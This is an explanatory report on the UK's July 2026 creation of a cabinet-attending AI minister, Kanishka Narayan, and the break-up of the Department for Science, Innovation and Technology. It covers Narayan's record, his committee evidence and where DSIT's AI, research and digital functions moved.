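# The UK's first cabinet-level AI minister and the break-up of its science and technology department (July 2026)

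## How the UK government handled AI before July 2026

On 20 July 2026, his first day as UK prime minister, Andy Burnham appointed Kanishka Narayan as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Narayan was the first minister with an AI brief to have the right to attend cabinet. The same day, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run most of the government's AI policy since February 2023. Its work went to enlarged business and culture departments and the offices around the prime minister.

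Narayan attends cabinet without being a member of it, and Burnham closed a department of more than 4,000 people without a vote in Parliament. Both are ordinary practice in Britain, though they may look odd from outside, and both are relevant to judging how significant the changes are.

### Ministers and the cabinet

The cabinet is the group of senior ministers that decides government policy. It meets weekly while Parliament is sitting, chaired by the prime minister. The prime minister, the chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) and every secretary of state are always full members, according to *Cabinet*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Once the cabinet agrees a position, all ministers must back it or resign. Ministers make many decisions without a meeting. The responsible minister writes to the colleagues concerned, and they meet only if they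 cannot agree in writing.

Secretaries of state lead departments and answer to Parliament for them. Below them are ministers of state, then parliamentary under-secretaries of state. The Institute for Government's *Government ministers* treats these two junior ranks as constitutionally similar. Ministers of state are politically more senior and often have much more to do, but the secretary of state decides what work to delegate to either rank. A title like "minister for AI" is therefore a poor guide to a minister's power. Such courtesy titles date from the 1970s, and prime ministers use them partly to advertise their priorities.

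A prime minister can also invite junior ministers to attend cabinet. They can join the discussion, but their department's secretary of state remains formally responsible for decisions. They sit farthest from the prime minister, and all but the attorney general earn less than full members. A few attend by convention, including the attorney general, who advises on the law. Others attend because the prime minister wants to draw attention to their subject, as Rishi Sunak did with his minister for countering illegal migration. Boris Johnson invited ten junior ministers in 2019 and cut the number to four in 2020, Sunak ended with nine, and Burnham has five, including Narayan.

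An invitation to attend cabinet lets a junior minister address every secretary of state, which is useful for a subject like AI that crosses departments. It doesn't bring the budget or legal powers that ministers need to carry out decisions. The Institute for Government also reports a general view that cabinet mostly approves what key ministers have already decided. If that is right, much of the attending minister's influence depends on whether the prime minister also listens to them outside cabinet meetings.

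Some junior ministers work for two departments at once, as Narayan now does. Former holders of such posts disagree about them. Jo Swinson, who handled equalities policy in two departments, told the Institute for Government that the arrangement helped in "preventing the silo mentality". Damian Green, who worked for both the interior and justice ministries, remembered "two bosses who may well have two different agendas".

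### Reorganising departments without a vote

A machinery of government change is a prime minister's decision to create, abolish, merge or rename departments, or to move work between them. The prime minister tells Parliament in a written statement, and the change can take effect at once. In October 2025, Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, used only two short paragraphs to put the Cabinet Office (the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet) in overall charge of a new digital identity scheme, "effective immediately" (UK Parliament, *Machinery of Government*, 2025).

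When the government moves work between departments, any legal changes follow later. Many Acts of Parliament give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so any secretary of state can use them and the Acts don't need amending. Acts that name a particular secretary of state need new wording. A new secretary of state must also become a legal person (a "corporation sole") so that the office, rather than the person holding it, can own property and take on liabilities. The *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* lets the government make these changes by Order in Council, an order the monarch makes on ministers' advice.

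DSIT itself was created this way, with Sunak announcing it on 7 February 2023 and the order following in April. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Secretaries of State for Energy Security* (2023), which officials wrote to accompany the order, states that the order gives legal force to a change "already announced by the Prime Minister", so no consultation was needed. UK Parliament's *Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023) lists the order as "made negative". Orders of this type become law when ministers make them, without Parliament's approval, and remain law unless either House votes to annul them.

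The old agriculture ministry was an exception because in law it had its own minister instead of a secretary of state. To close it, each House of Parliament had to formally ask the Queen to make the *Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (Dissolution) Order 2002*, as the order's opening records. DSIT had a secretary of state, so Burnham did not need such a request.

In *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy (2010) defend the prime minister's freedom to reorganise departments as a powerful tool for meeting new policy challenges and showing voters what a government cares about. But the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new department at at least £15 million, and estimates that lost productivity can add as much as £34 million while staff adjust. Some new departments are also short-lived.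 The business and energy department that Sunak broke up to make DSIT had existed for only six and a half years, as Civil Service World pointed out at the time.

### What Sunak built in 2023

DSIT was nearly three and a half years old when Burnham abolished it, though some press reports wrongly put its age at under two years. Sunak formed it by taking science, research and intellectual property from the business department, telecoms and data from the culture department, and two smaller units from the Cabinet Office. He set out its purpose in the UK Government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), which was to put the UK "at the forefront of global scientific and technological advancement" and connect basic research to companies and jobs.

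The paper, published a little over two months after ChatGPT's release, gave DSIT six priority outcomes, on matters such as research spending, broadband and online safety for children. AI appeared in them only once, at the end of the fifth, as "our pro-innovation approach to regulating AI".

The public bodies that DSIT took over from the business department included UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, and the Intellectual Property Office (IPO). The IPO handles patents, trade marks and designs, as well as copyright policy, so from 2023 a single secretary of state was responsible for both copyright and AI.

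In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government calls the creation of DSIT a rare reorganisation with a clear logic, because it brought related policy areas together. She concedes that DSIT at first struggled to influence other departments.

### The Foundation Model Taskforce

AI became a higher priority within months. In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI.

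The arrangement was unusual for Whitehall. Hogarth came from outside government and, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, reported directly to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. He also had delegated authority, so he and his team could make decisions quickly without sending each one through a department. Ministers based the arrangement on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought the UK's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Because Hogarth was an investor, he agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

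The taskforce's first job was safety research ahead of the global AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park that November. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models for this research. Around the time of the summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute within DSIT, and in February 2025 Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had grown to over 100 technical staff.

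Burnham's government returned to the taskforce idea in July 2026, setting up an AI Taskforce in the new office that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

### Digital government moves in

On 8 July 2024, days after Labour won the general election under Starmer, DSIT announced that three teams would join it from the Cabinet Office. The largest was the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds online public services and sets standards for them. The Central Digital and Data Office handled digital strategy across departments, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) built AI tools for the public sector. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state, wanted DSIT to become the centre for digital expertise in government. In January 2025 the three teams merged with the Geospatial Commission, which works on location data, under the GDS name, according to the Government Digital Service's *Incubator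 for Artificial Intelligence*.

The legal order completing the move came into force only in June 2025, eleven months after the announcement, as PublicTechnology's *GDS signs £20m AWS cloud hosting deal after formal completion of DSIT* (2025) reported. DSIT's staff grew from the equivalent of 2,434 full-time workers in May 2025 to 3,368 in June, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT staff numbers increase by more than half as GDS moves in* (2025). Dunlop also mentions trouble filling senior posts. The move is a recent precedent for how long the 2026 division might take to settle, though it involved only moving a handful of teams into a single department.

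DSIT then took on responsibility for government cybersecurity in June 2025, and absorbed its broadband agency that November and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. The Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and computing, also started in November 2025.

### DSIT in early July 2026

Liz Kendall had been secretary of state since the previous September. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, was science minister, and Ian Murray was a minister of state. Narayan was already responsible for AI, and Computer Weekly published a comment welcoming Burnham's decision to keep him on. Emran Mian, the permanent secretary, was the department's top civil servant and personally accountable to Parliament for its spending.

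DSIT had 4,302 people on its core payroll in June 2026 (DSIT, 2026), nearly double the number two years earlier. UKRI employed another 7,775 and the IPO 1,777.

DSIT's budget was divided differently from its workforce, with most of the money going to scientific research. DSIT (2026) asked Parliament for £15.2 billion of capital spending in 2026–27, a category that includes research grants, and £918 million for day-to-day costs. About 61% of the capital, £9.25 billion, went to UKRI. Digital government received very little of the capital but around two-fifths of the day-to-day money, £362 million. The summary of main spending areas did not list AI separately. The budget heading that included AI also covered other digital and telecoms work and two regulators, and came to £451 million of capital, or 3%. This figure leaves out AI spending by UKRI and GDS.

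Kendall and Mian gave evidence to MPs on 8 July, twelve days before the department's abolition (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When the chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Kendall for her most significant achievements, she put AI first, citing the £500 million sovereign AI fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. She then listed the ban on social media services for under-16s, followed by her work for women in science and technology. She called AI the engine "not just of economic power but of hard power". She argued that no single country could control every stage of AI production, so Britain should back its own chip companies and new kinds of model, and build enough data centres at home to avoid depending on the United States.

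The two hours of questions also covered university finances, deepfakes, copyright, drug prices, stolen phones and the switch-off of old mobile networks. George Freeman, a Conservative former science minister, complained that the department had become "very AI-focused". Kendall rejected this. Mian said that much of Britain's strength in AI came from its universities anyway, and pointed to £60 million from UKRI for two university consortia to develop British models.

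The sharpest exchanges were about physics. One of UKRI's research councils had a flat budget and rising costs, and MPs wanted to know who would be accountable for any cuts. Kendall said that ministers set the overall budget and broad priorities, while UKRI made the detailed funding decisions. Onwurah replied that the committee was "very confused as to who is accountable and responsible". A common worry about the 2026 break-up is that it leaves unclear who is responsible for what, but MPs were already making that complaint, at least about research funding, when everything was in one department.

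Maya Ellis, a Lancashire MP, asked what DSIT would do for areas without an elected mayor, in view of "a possible new northern-minded PM". Kendall replied that these areas needed to move quickly towards devolution and that UKRI had to take responsibility for every region in the meantime. A £500 million fund for local innovation would pass to established mayoral authorities at the next spending review.

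## Kanishka Narayan's career and record before the appointment

Kanishka Narayan had been an MP for just over two years when Burnham brought him into cabinet meetings. He was born in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and his family comes from Muzaffarpur, according to the British Asian newspaper Eastern Eye. They moved to Cardiff when he was 12. In his first Commons speech (Hansard, 2024), he recalled his parents working night shifts on the minimum wage. He told the journalist Zoe Crowther (2025), in *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, that he was the only child in his school without a laptop and had to use the computers at a public library. He traces his interest in technology as a way to equalise opportunity to that experience.

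He won a scholarship to Eton, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and later took an MBA at Stanford.

Most of the detail about his working life comes from *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a September 2025 profile in Transformer. He joined the civil service under the coalition government and left in 2016. SXSW London's speaker biography, *Kanishka Narayan*, lists senior adviser at the Cabinet Office and adviser to the environment secretary among his posts there. He then spent three years at the investment bank Lazard, worked with the venture capital firm Atomico while studying at Stanford, and later spent about two years at Clocktower, which invests in financial technology. He also advised Labour's front bench as its head of tech policy.

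Narayan told the Commons that he had spent "the last decade on the frontline of investment", backing inventors of AI and other software. That somewhat overstates his experience, since he had left the civil service only eight years earlier and spent three of those years advising clients at a bank. The law firm Akin, in *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), calls him a "Professor of AI and Public Policy", which looks wrong because neither the Transformer profile nor the speaker biography mentions an academic post.

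In July 2024 he took Vale of Glamorgan, a coastal seat west of Cardiff, from the Conservatives with 38.7% of the vote. UK Parliament's *Vale of Glamorgan* gives his majority as 4,216. He was the first Welsh MP from an ethnic minority. He soon became a parliamentary private secretary, an unpaid aide to ministers, in the environment department. While in that role, he launched a campaign that promised 1,000 technology jobs in the constituency by 2030, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*.

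### His first ministerial post, and the AI ministers before him

Starmer made Narayan a parliamentary under-secretary of state at DSIT, the lowest ministerial rank, on 7 September 2025. The government's page for the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, lists its responsibilities as AI opportunities, the AI Security Institute, the Intellectual Property Office, semiconductors, "Tech for Growth" and online safety.

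*Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty, 2026) reports that some people thought this was too much for one junior minister, but doesn't name them. His predecessor, Feryal Clark, had a longer list. Her page, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, has twelve entries, including cybersecurity, digital identity and digital public services as well as AISI and the IPO. It doesn't include online safety, which took up a good deal of Narayan's attention. He and Kendall met bereaved families, and he dealt with the communications regulator, Ofcom, on enforcement.

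The post also excluded the use of AI in public services, which an outsider might expect an AI minister to oversee. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that he was "definitely not responsible" for it. That was the job of Ian Murray, another DSIT minister. Narayan took on public sector adoption of AI only when he was promoted in July 2026, and he lost responsibility for the IPO and online safety at the same time.

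Clark held her post from July 2024 until Narayan replaced her. *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety*, an unofficial list of holders, lists Viscount Camrose before her, as minister for AI and intellectual property under Sunak from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024. So Narayan was the third minister with AI in his title. In July 2026 he became the first of the three to attend cabinet, to hold a post above the lowest ministerial rank and to have a title that covered AI alone.

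Insiders told Transformer in 2025 that they expected Narayan to have more influence than Clark. Downing Street had apparently picked him for his technical background, and he might have room to shape policy because Kendall seemed more interested in other subjects.

### Regulation

Narayan gave his fullest account of AI regulation on 25 February 2026 to the Joint Committee, which is made up of MPs and peers. He wanted to regulate particular harms rather than AI as a technology. On this view, privacy, equality and online safety law applies to a company in the same way whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. Existing regulators enforce that law, mostly after a product is released. He thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine, which needs approval before sale.

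Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system's release if they found serious risks. He could point only to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for decisions that computers make without human involvement. She told him that three regulators had already said none of them could approve or reject a new AI product. He didn't dispute this, but argued that AISI's testing before release filled part of the gap. That is at best a partial answer, because AISI focuses on the largest developers' models and can't stop a release.

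Onwurah, who had joined the session as a guest, asked about a review of gaps in AI regulation that her science committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen any single review of that kind. Ministers had looked at online safety, found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and asked Parliament for powers to bring them in. When Onwurah pressed him for an example from another field, he instead described the government's general methods for finding gaps. He accepted that he could not speak for regulators outside DSIT's area.

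She then asked who was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government. He said that each department was responsible for its own standards and that GDS published shared ones. He didn't know what powers GDS had to enforce them, and offered to write to her.

He also gave no date for ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first legally binding international agreement on the subject, which the UK had signed about 18 months earlier. He saw "no significant obstacles", only a lot of work. He left open whether the UK would apply the convention's obligations to all private companies, which is probably the hardest part. He listed several legal routes to compensation for people harmed by AI, but worried that offenders would automate faster than the regulators pursuing them.

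The chair, Lord Alton, ended by praising Narayan's competence and "deep knowledge". The committee was less persuaded by the policy. Its September 2026 report concluded that the UK needed an AI bill to protect human rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Risk and the AI Security Institute

As a backbencher in late 2024, Narayan told an AI conference that politicians should discuss catastrophic risks and more immediate ones together. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, told Transformer that he had talked with Narayan about losing control of AI models and found him "concerned, open-minded".

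His emphasis varied in office. He told the Joint Committee that the 2023 Bletchley Park summit had been "a very insular, elite conversation" about the distant future. He much preferred the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which he had just attended, because governments there discussed harms people already face, such as threats to children's safety and violence against women.

On 8 July, the day of Kendall's last hearing as secretary of state, Narayan sounded more worried when he gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Charlie Maynard MP read out a government report's warning that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan answered that this was unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. He said AISI studied loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological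 and chemical weapons, and he called the risks from advanced AI "the single most important set of risks for our country". It is hard to tell from two hearings whether he had changed his mind or was responding to different questions.

Both committees asked whether AISI should have legal powers instead of relying on companies' goodwill. In February Narayan said he saw no reason to change the arrangement but would keep it under review. In July Maynard argued that the voluntary system was already inadequate. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them.

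Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail on the tests. As far as he knew, the UK was the only country outside the United States that could test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law. He asked why the UK should replace a method that was working. He would not commit to legislation, but this time he said he was "not at all ruling out" a legal footing for AISI.

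His argument has some force, since a British law might not get much more out of companies based in America. But he also called the UK's access "very tenuous", and without legal powers the government could do little if a company withdrew it. Narayan agreed when Maynard pointed out that the UK could not stop a dangerous model from being released. He said it couldn't stop capable Chinese models from spreading either, so the country had to become more resilient.

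### Jobs

At the same hearing Narayan said that UK data showed no net job losses from AI and no consistent pattern by age, gender or region. He still thought people had good reasons to worry. The AI industry had taken about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue in 2023, he said, but now took less than two days, and models could do a growing range of tasks. Well-paid office work and occupations that employ many women looked most exposed, although earlier waves of technology had tended to favour those groups. He stressed that this estimate of exposure was theoretical, based on the tasks in each job, and that there was not yet good evidence of actual effects.

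Justin Madders, another committee member, complained that the government's AI and future of work unit had produced little since a press release in January, and asked how many people worked there. Narayan said the unit had grown into the AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson, and had recently published its first major work on AI's effect on jobs. He didn't have a staff number but promised to send one.

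### From adoption to sovereignty

In his first months as minister, Narayan mainly argued that Britain should concentrate on using AI well. He told Crowther in October 2025 that Silicon Valley might lead in large language models, but Britain could be "the world's best adoption nation", particularly in healthcare and public services. He thought this depended on winning public trust. A recent poll had found that 39% of UK adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and only 20% as an opportunity. Crowther also asked about Starmer's claim that technology could save the public sector up to £45 billion a year, which a former Labour adviser had called unrealistic. Narayan did not defend or disown the figure, and said he was more interested in "the execution".

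He took the same message to New Delhi in February 2026, where he and the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, led the UK delegation. The government's press release, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), quotes him on cutting waiting times and creating jobs. He told Eastern Eye that Britain and India could become the best places in the world for adopting AI, even if the biggest laboratories were in America or China. He also said that people in both countries should build AI themselves rather than just watch others do it.

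By July he was trying to combine the two. He told the Business and Trade Committee that most of the government's effort went into adoption, but that Britain would also compete in selected areas of research, such as drug discovery and computer vision. He said the government would not spend large sums of public money on a language model to rival the American ones.

Narayan said British "sovereignty" in AI had become his obsession in the job. He defined it as reliable access to what a country needs for AI and the ability to shape the technology according to its own values. To achieve this, he said, Britain should first get enough chips, then buy from a wider range of suppliers, and finally make its own products where it has particular strengths. He said he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips.

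Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked whether this reduced dependence on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. American companies were also among those that benefited most from AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up planning and power connections for data centres. Narayan accepted that most of the money spent on data centres went abroad, because foreign companies make the chips. He still defended the zones because British AI companies need computing power now, and he hoped British chips would start to replace foreign ones in three to five years.

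Burnham was days from taking office, and Byrne mentioned a *Financial Times* report that Burnham's team was uneasy about a US-centred approach and "unfettered tech boosterism". Narayan declined to predict Burnham's policy. He said he and Kendall had already turned towards smaller technology companies and British sovereignty. Byrne finished by asking each minister for one minute of advice to Burnham on AI. Narayan advised making chips in Britain and supporting AI industries across the country. For "a true Labour vision of state capacity", he pointed to public bodies including AISI, the AI Economics Institute and the government's sovereign AI fund.

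## The first days: a cabinet seat for AI and the division of DSIT

DSIT's future was in doubt within ten days of that hearing. Around 17 and 18 July, the press reported that officials had been told to draft the department's abolition. On the morning of 20 July, *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Burnham was still weighing the closure and faced a backlash from technology leaders. Burnham went ahead with the closure that day.

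### 20 to 22 July

Burnham was still announcing ministers late in the evening of 20 July. Liz Kendall left the government, as did Peter Kyle, who had run DSIT before her and then moved to the business department. Shortly before 10pm, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds was returning as business secretary, with science added to his job. At 10.14pm, LabourList (2026) reported that Lisa Nandy was staying on as secretary for culture, media and sport. Her title did not yet include "Digital".

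The final titles are in the government's list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), which it updated until 23 July. Reynolds became Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, heading a renamed department (BIST). Nandy's department became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Louise Haigh took charge of the Cabinet Office and became First Secretary of State, a title that marks her as senior to the other secretaries of state. Nobody had held it since Dominic Raab in 2021 (Markson, 2026, *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*). Haigh had been out of government since resigning as transport secretary in November 2024.

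*Ministerial Appointments* lists Narayan as holding a joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST, so he works under both Haigh and Reynolds. The AI post was less unusual than some of the coverage implied, because Burnham also gave Hamish Falconer a joint post, in the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office. Falconer handles relations with Europe and the devolved governments, and he also attends cabinet.

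Among DSIT's other ministers, Ian Murray, who had been responsible for AI in public services, moved to DCMS, and Patrick Vallance left the government. Vallance later returned to AI policy as chair of the new AI Taskforce. The science job went to Chris McDonald, already a minister in the business department, who also took on a second post at the health department.

On 21 July the government set out the reorganisation in a statement to Parliament, which press reports attribute to Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords. Around midday, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) still treated the future home of GDS as an open question. (DBT was the Department for Business and Trade.) The government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, on 22 July. Five days later it revised the page to shorten the acronym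 for DBT's successor from DBIST to BIST.

### The plan to "rewire the state"

The government divided DSIT as part of a larger reorganisation, mostly unrelated to technology, that it described as rewiring the state.

A new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) sits at the top. It brings together No. 10, a new office called No. 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and cabinet. According to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* (2026), the OPMC is led by Antonia Romeo, who as cabinet secretary is the country's most senior civil servant, and Haigh is based there.

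No. 10 North is in Manchester, where Burnham was mayor before he returned to national politics. It is responsible for regional growth and devolution, the transfer of powers from central government to local leaders. It took over strategy on both from the housing and local government department, and local growth policy from the Treasury. The government argued that two closely related policies had been developing separately.

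The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* treats Haigh's appointment to lead No. 10 North as a serious attempt to move power away from Whitehall, consistent with Burnham's long-standing complaint that Britain is too centralised. That is fair geographically, but the two transfers moved work from departments with their own secretaries of state into the prime minister's office, which is also a kind of centralisation. Whether power moves away from Whitehall depends largely on how much No. 10 North hands on to mayors and councils.

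The third new body, the OneGov Delivery Agency, runs services that departments share, such as recruitment, pensions, security vetting and the government car service. It is one of the Cabinet Office's organisations but operates at arm's length from ministers.

The Cabinet Office also gave up several policy teams because the government wanted a smaller centre of government. Equality policy went to the housing department, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority went to the Department for Work and Pensions. BIST received the Investment Security Unit, which administers the National Security and Investment Act. That law lets ministers examine and block takeovers that could threaten national security.

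The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and AISI, while the new AI Taskforce went into the OPMC. The boundary between the two is unclear, because the OPMC includes the core of the Cabinet Office, but the Cabinet Office also still exists as a department. Officials seem to use the names loosely. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary* announced a new job for Little and described her as permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, while Romeo praised her record "at OPMC". Narayan's letters carry the Cabinet Office's address.

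### The government's reasons

The government's general argument for closing DSIT was that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all industry, culture and public services. On this view, a technology department separates technology from the areas where it matters, so the work should sit with the ministers responsible for those areas, such as business and media.

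According to the fact sheet, BIST was intended to be a single department that could support an innovation from basic research through to a growing company, with closer links to two public investors, the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund. Sunak made a similar case in 2023 for DSIT, which took science out of the business department, but Burnham used it to put science back.

The government wanted one department, DCMS, to oversee telecoms, media and online safety because people now get news and entertainment from newspapers, broadcasters and social media without distinguishing much between them. DCMS was already responsible for youth policy, which fits well with protecting children online. The government's reasons for moving GDS to DCMS were weaker. Ministers referred to the "inseparable nature of culture and technology" and said that DCMS would continue to modernise public services,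 but neither point explains why a culture department is a better base than any other for building the government's websites.

AI got a separate justification. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* quotes Smith as saying that the scale of AI advances requires "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". This is in some tension with the argument for closing DSIT, which was that technology policy should be spread across departments because it affects everything. Ministers were centralising AI for the same reason. The two decisions can be reconciled if the centre sets the strategy and departments apply it. It is harder to see why digital government, which also involves every department, didn't get the same treatment as AI.

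In the fact sheet, the government did not criticise DSIT's performance or put a figure on costs or savings.

### Where the work went

The table below shows the main moves. Most entries come from the fact sheet, but those for research bodies, the Intellectual Property Office and cybersecurity come from an internal document that DSIT confirmed, according to Computer Weekly.

| Function | Before 20 July 2026 | After |
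|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, with the AI Taskforce in the OPMC |
| Public sector AI adoption | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Sovereign AI Unit | DSIT | Not stated in July |
| Research funding, including UKRI and ARIA | DSIT | BIST |
| Intellectual Property Office | DSIT | BIST |
| UK Space Agency, Met Office and National Physical Laboratory | DSIT | BIST |
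| Government Digital Service | DSIT | DCMS |
| Telecoms and digital infrastructure | DSIT | DCMS |
| Online safety | DSIT | DCMS |
| Cybersecurity | DSIT | DCMS |
| Digital identity | Cabinet Office (policy), with a team in DSIT | DCMS |
| Investment security | Cabinet Office | BIST |
| Sponsorship of the data protection regulator | DSIT | Not stated in July |

ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research. Two departments previously shared responsibility for digital identity because Starmer had put the Cabinet Office in charge of his national digital ID scheme in October 2025. Burnham cancelled the scheme, but wider policy on digital identity continues.

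Surprisingly, the government did not specify in its first announcements where the Sovereign AI Unit, an investment fund for AI companies, would go. It could have gone to the Cabinet Office with AI strategy or to BIST with innovation.

The other gap is the sponsorship of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO decides cases independently, but a sponsoring department oversees its funding and answers for it in Parliament. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported soon after the announcement that the ICO's new sponsor was not yet known. This matters for AI because companies train and run many AI systems on personal data.

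DSIT's work went three ways, with AI strategy and AISI moving to the Cabinet Office. Short accounts often say instead that Burnham merged DSIT into the business department, as Civil Service World did in its headline. Narayan's joint post makes this an easy mistake, and even specialists got the wrong impression. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, told Computer Weekly she was worried about responsibility for AI moving "from the science department to the business department".

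UKRI, which received most of DSIT's budget, went to BIST. Global Government Forum reported that most of DSIT's functions were moving to DCMS, which may be right by number of policy areas but is wrong by budget. The part that went to the centre of government, and that brought Narayan his seat at the cabinet table, was small by comparison.

Dunlop describes most of the division as a return to how things were before DSIT existed, which is true of science and telecoms. The big exception is GDS, which had come from the Cabinet Office and now had to settle into its third department since 2024.

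### Carrying out the transfer

On 22 July, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee wrote to Reynolds asking for details of his department's remit, ministerial responsibilities and budget transfers, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026).

Chi Onwurah, whose committee had questioned Kendall two weeks before the closure, wrote to all three secretaries of state on 3 August. Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reports that she asked when each DSIT team would complete its move, whether there would still be ministers dedicated to online safety and digital infrastructure, and whether the list of destinations in the press was accurate. DSIT may have confirmed the list to a journalist, but ministers had not confirmed it to Parliament or, she suggested, to the thousands of civil servants it covered. She saw merit in the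 "big picture idea" of embedding technology policy across government, but complained that a fortnight had passed without a detailed statement.

She asked for an answer by 21 August. Reynolds, Nandy and Haigh sent a joint letter on 8 September, and six outside witnesses gave evidence a week later (Science and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). The letter showed that the division was still incomplete. After more than seven weeks, a small number of policy areas and corporate functions still had no permanent department, though ministers expected to settle this by the end of September (MLex, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*, 2026).

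By then the new departments were doing much of DSIT's old work. On 4 August, Markson (2026) reported in *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* that Storey, the top civil servant at DCMS, had taken over from Emran Mian of DSIT as head of the government's digital specialists. BIST took longer to get a permanent head. Amanda Brooks ran it in the interim until the government chose Cat Little on 8 September, but Little was to stay at the Cabinet Office until it found her successor.

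A dispute over ARIA shows how the division worked in practice. Its chair, Matt Clifford, was taking a job at the AI company Anthropic, and Onwurah wrote to ministers about the conflict of interest. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, replied on 18 September that BIST's interim permanent secretary had agreed safeguards with Clifford in August, that Clifford had since resigned, and that he would stay until 6 November while BIST looked for a replacement. So BIST was exercising DSIT's old responsibilities within weeks of the announcement. But McDonald left Onwurah's questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately, whereas before July both replies would have come from the same department.

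In September, Parliament and the cabinet rearranged their committees to match the reorganisation. *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (Research Agenda, 2026) reports that the Business and Trade Committee took over scrutiny of all of BIST. Onwurah's committee lost "Innovation" from its name and was officially left to scrutinise only the Government Office for Science, the small body that supports the chief scientific adviser.

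Burnham also cut the number of cabinet committees, smaller groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, from 12 to seven. He abolished the committee on digital and technology, which had dealt with research and with digital transformation across departments. No remaining committee has a specific brief for science or technology. This makes Narayan's promotion somewhat less significant because, although he joined the full cabinet, the government lost the smaller forum where ministers could have settled technology questions in detail.

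The Privy Council (2026) records that Reynolds took his oath on 21 July as "Secretary of State for Business Innovation, Science and Trade (Business and Trade)". The words in brackets are probably the title he still held in law until an order could give effect to the new one. An order can also transfer any property, contracts and liabilities held by the secretary of state for DSIT.

This kind of delay is normal. *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), the order that gave DSIT a legal footing, came into force nearly three months after Sunak announced the department. It defined some of the functions it covered as ones already "entrusted" to the new ministers. On the same timetable, an order for the 2026 changes would have taken effect in mid-October, but it is unclear whether the government kept to that timetable. AISI's move probably depended least on an order, since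 the institute has no legal powers to transfer.

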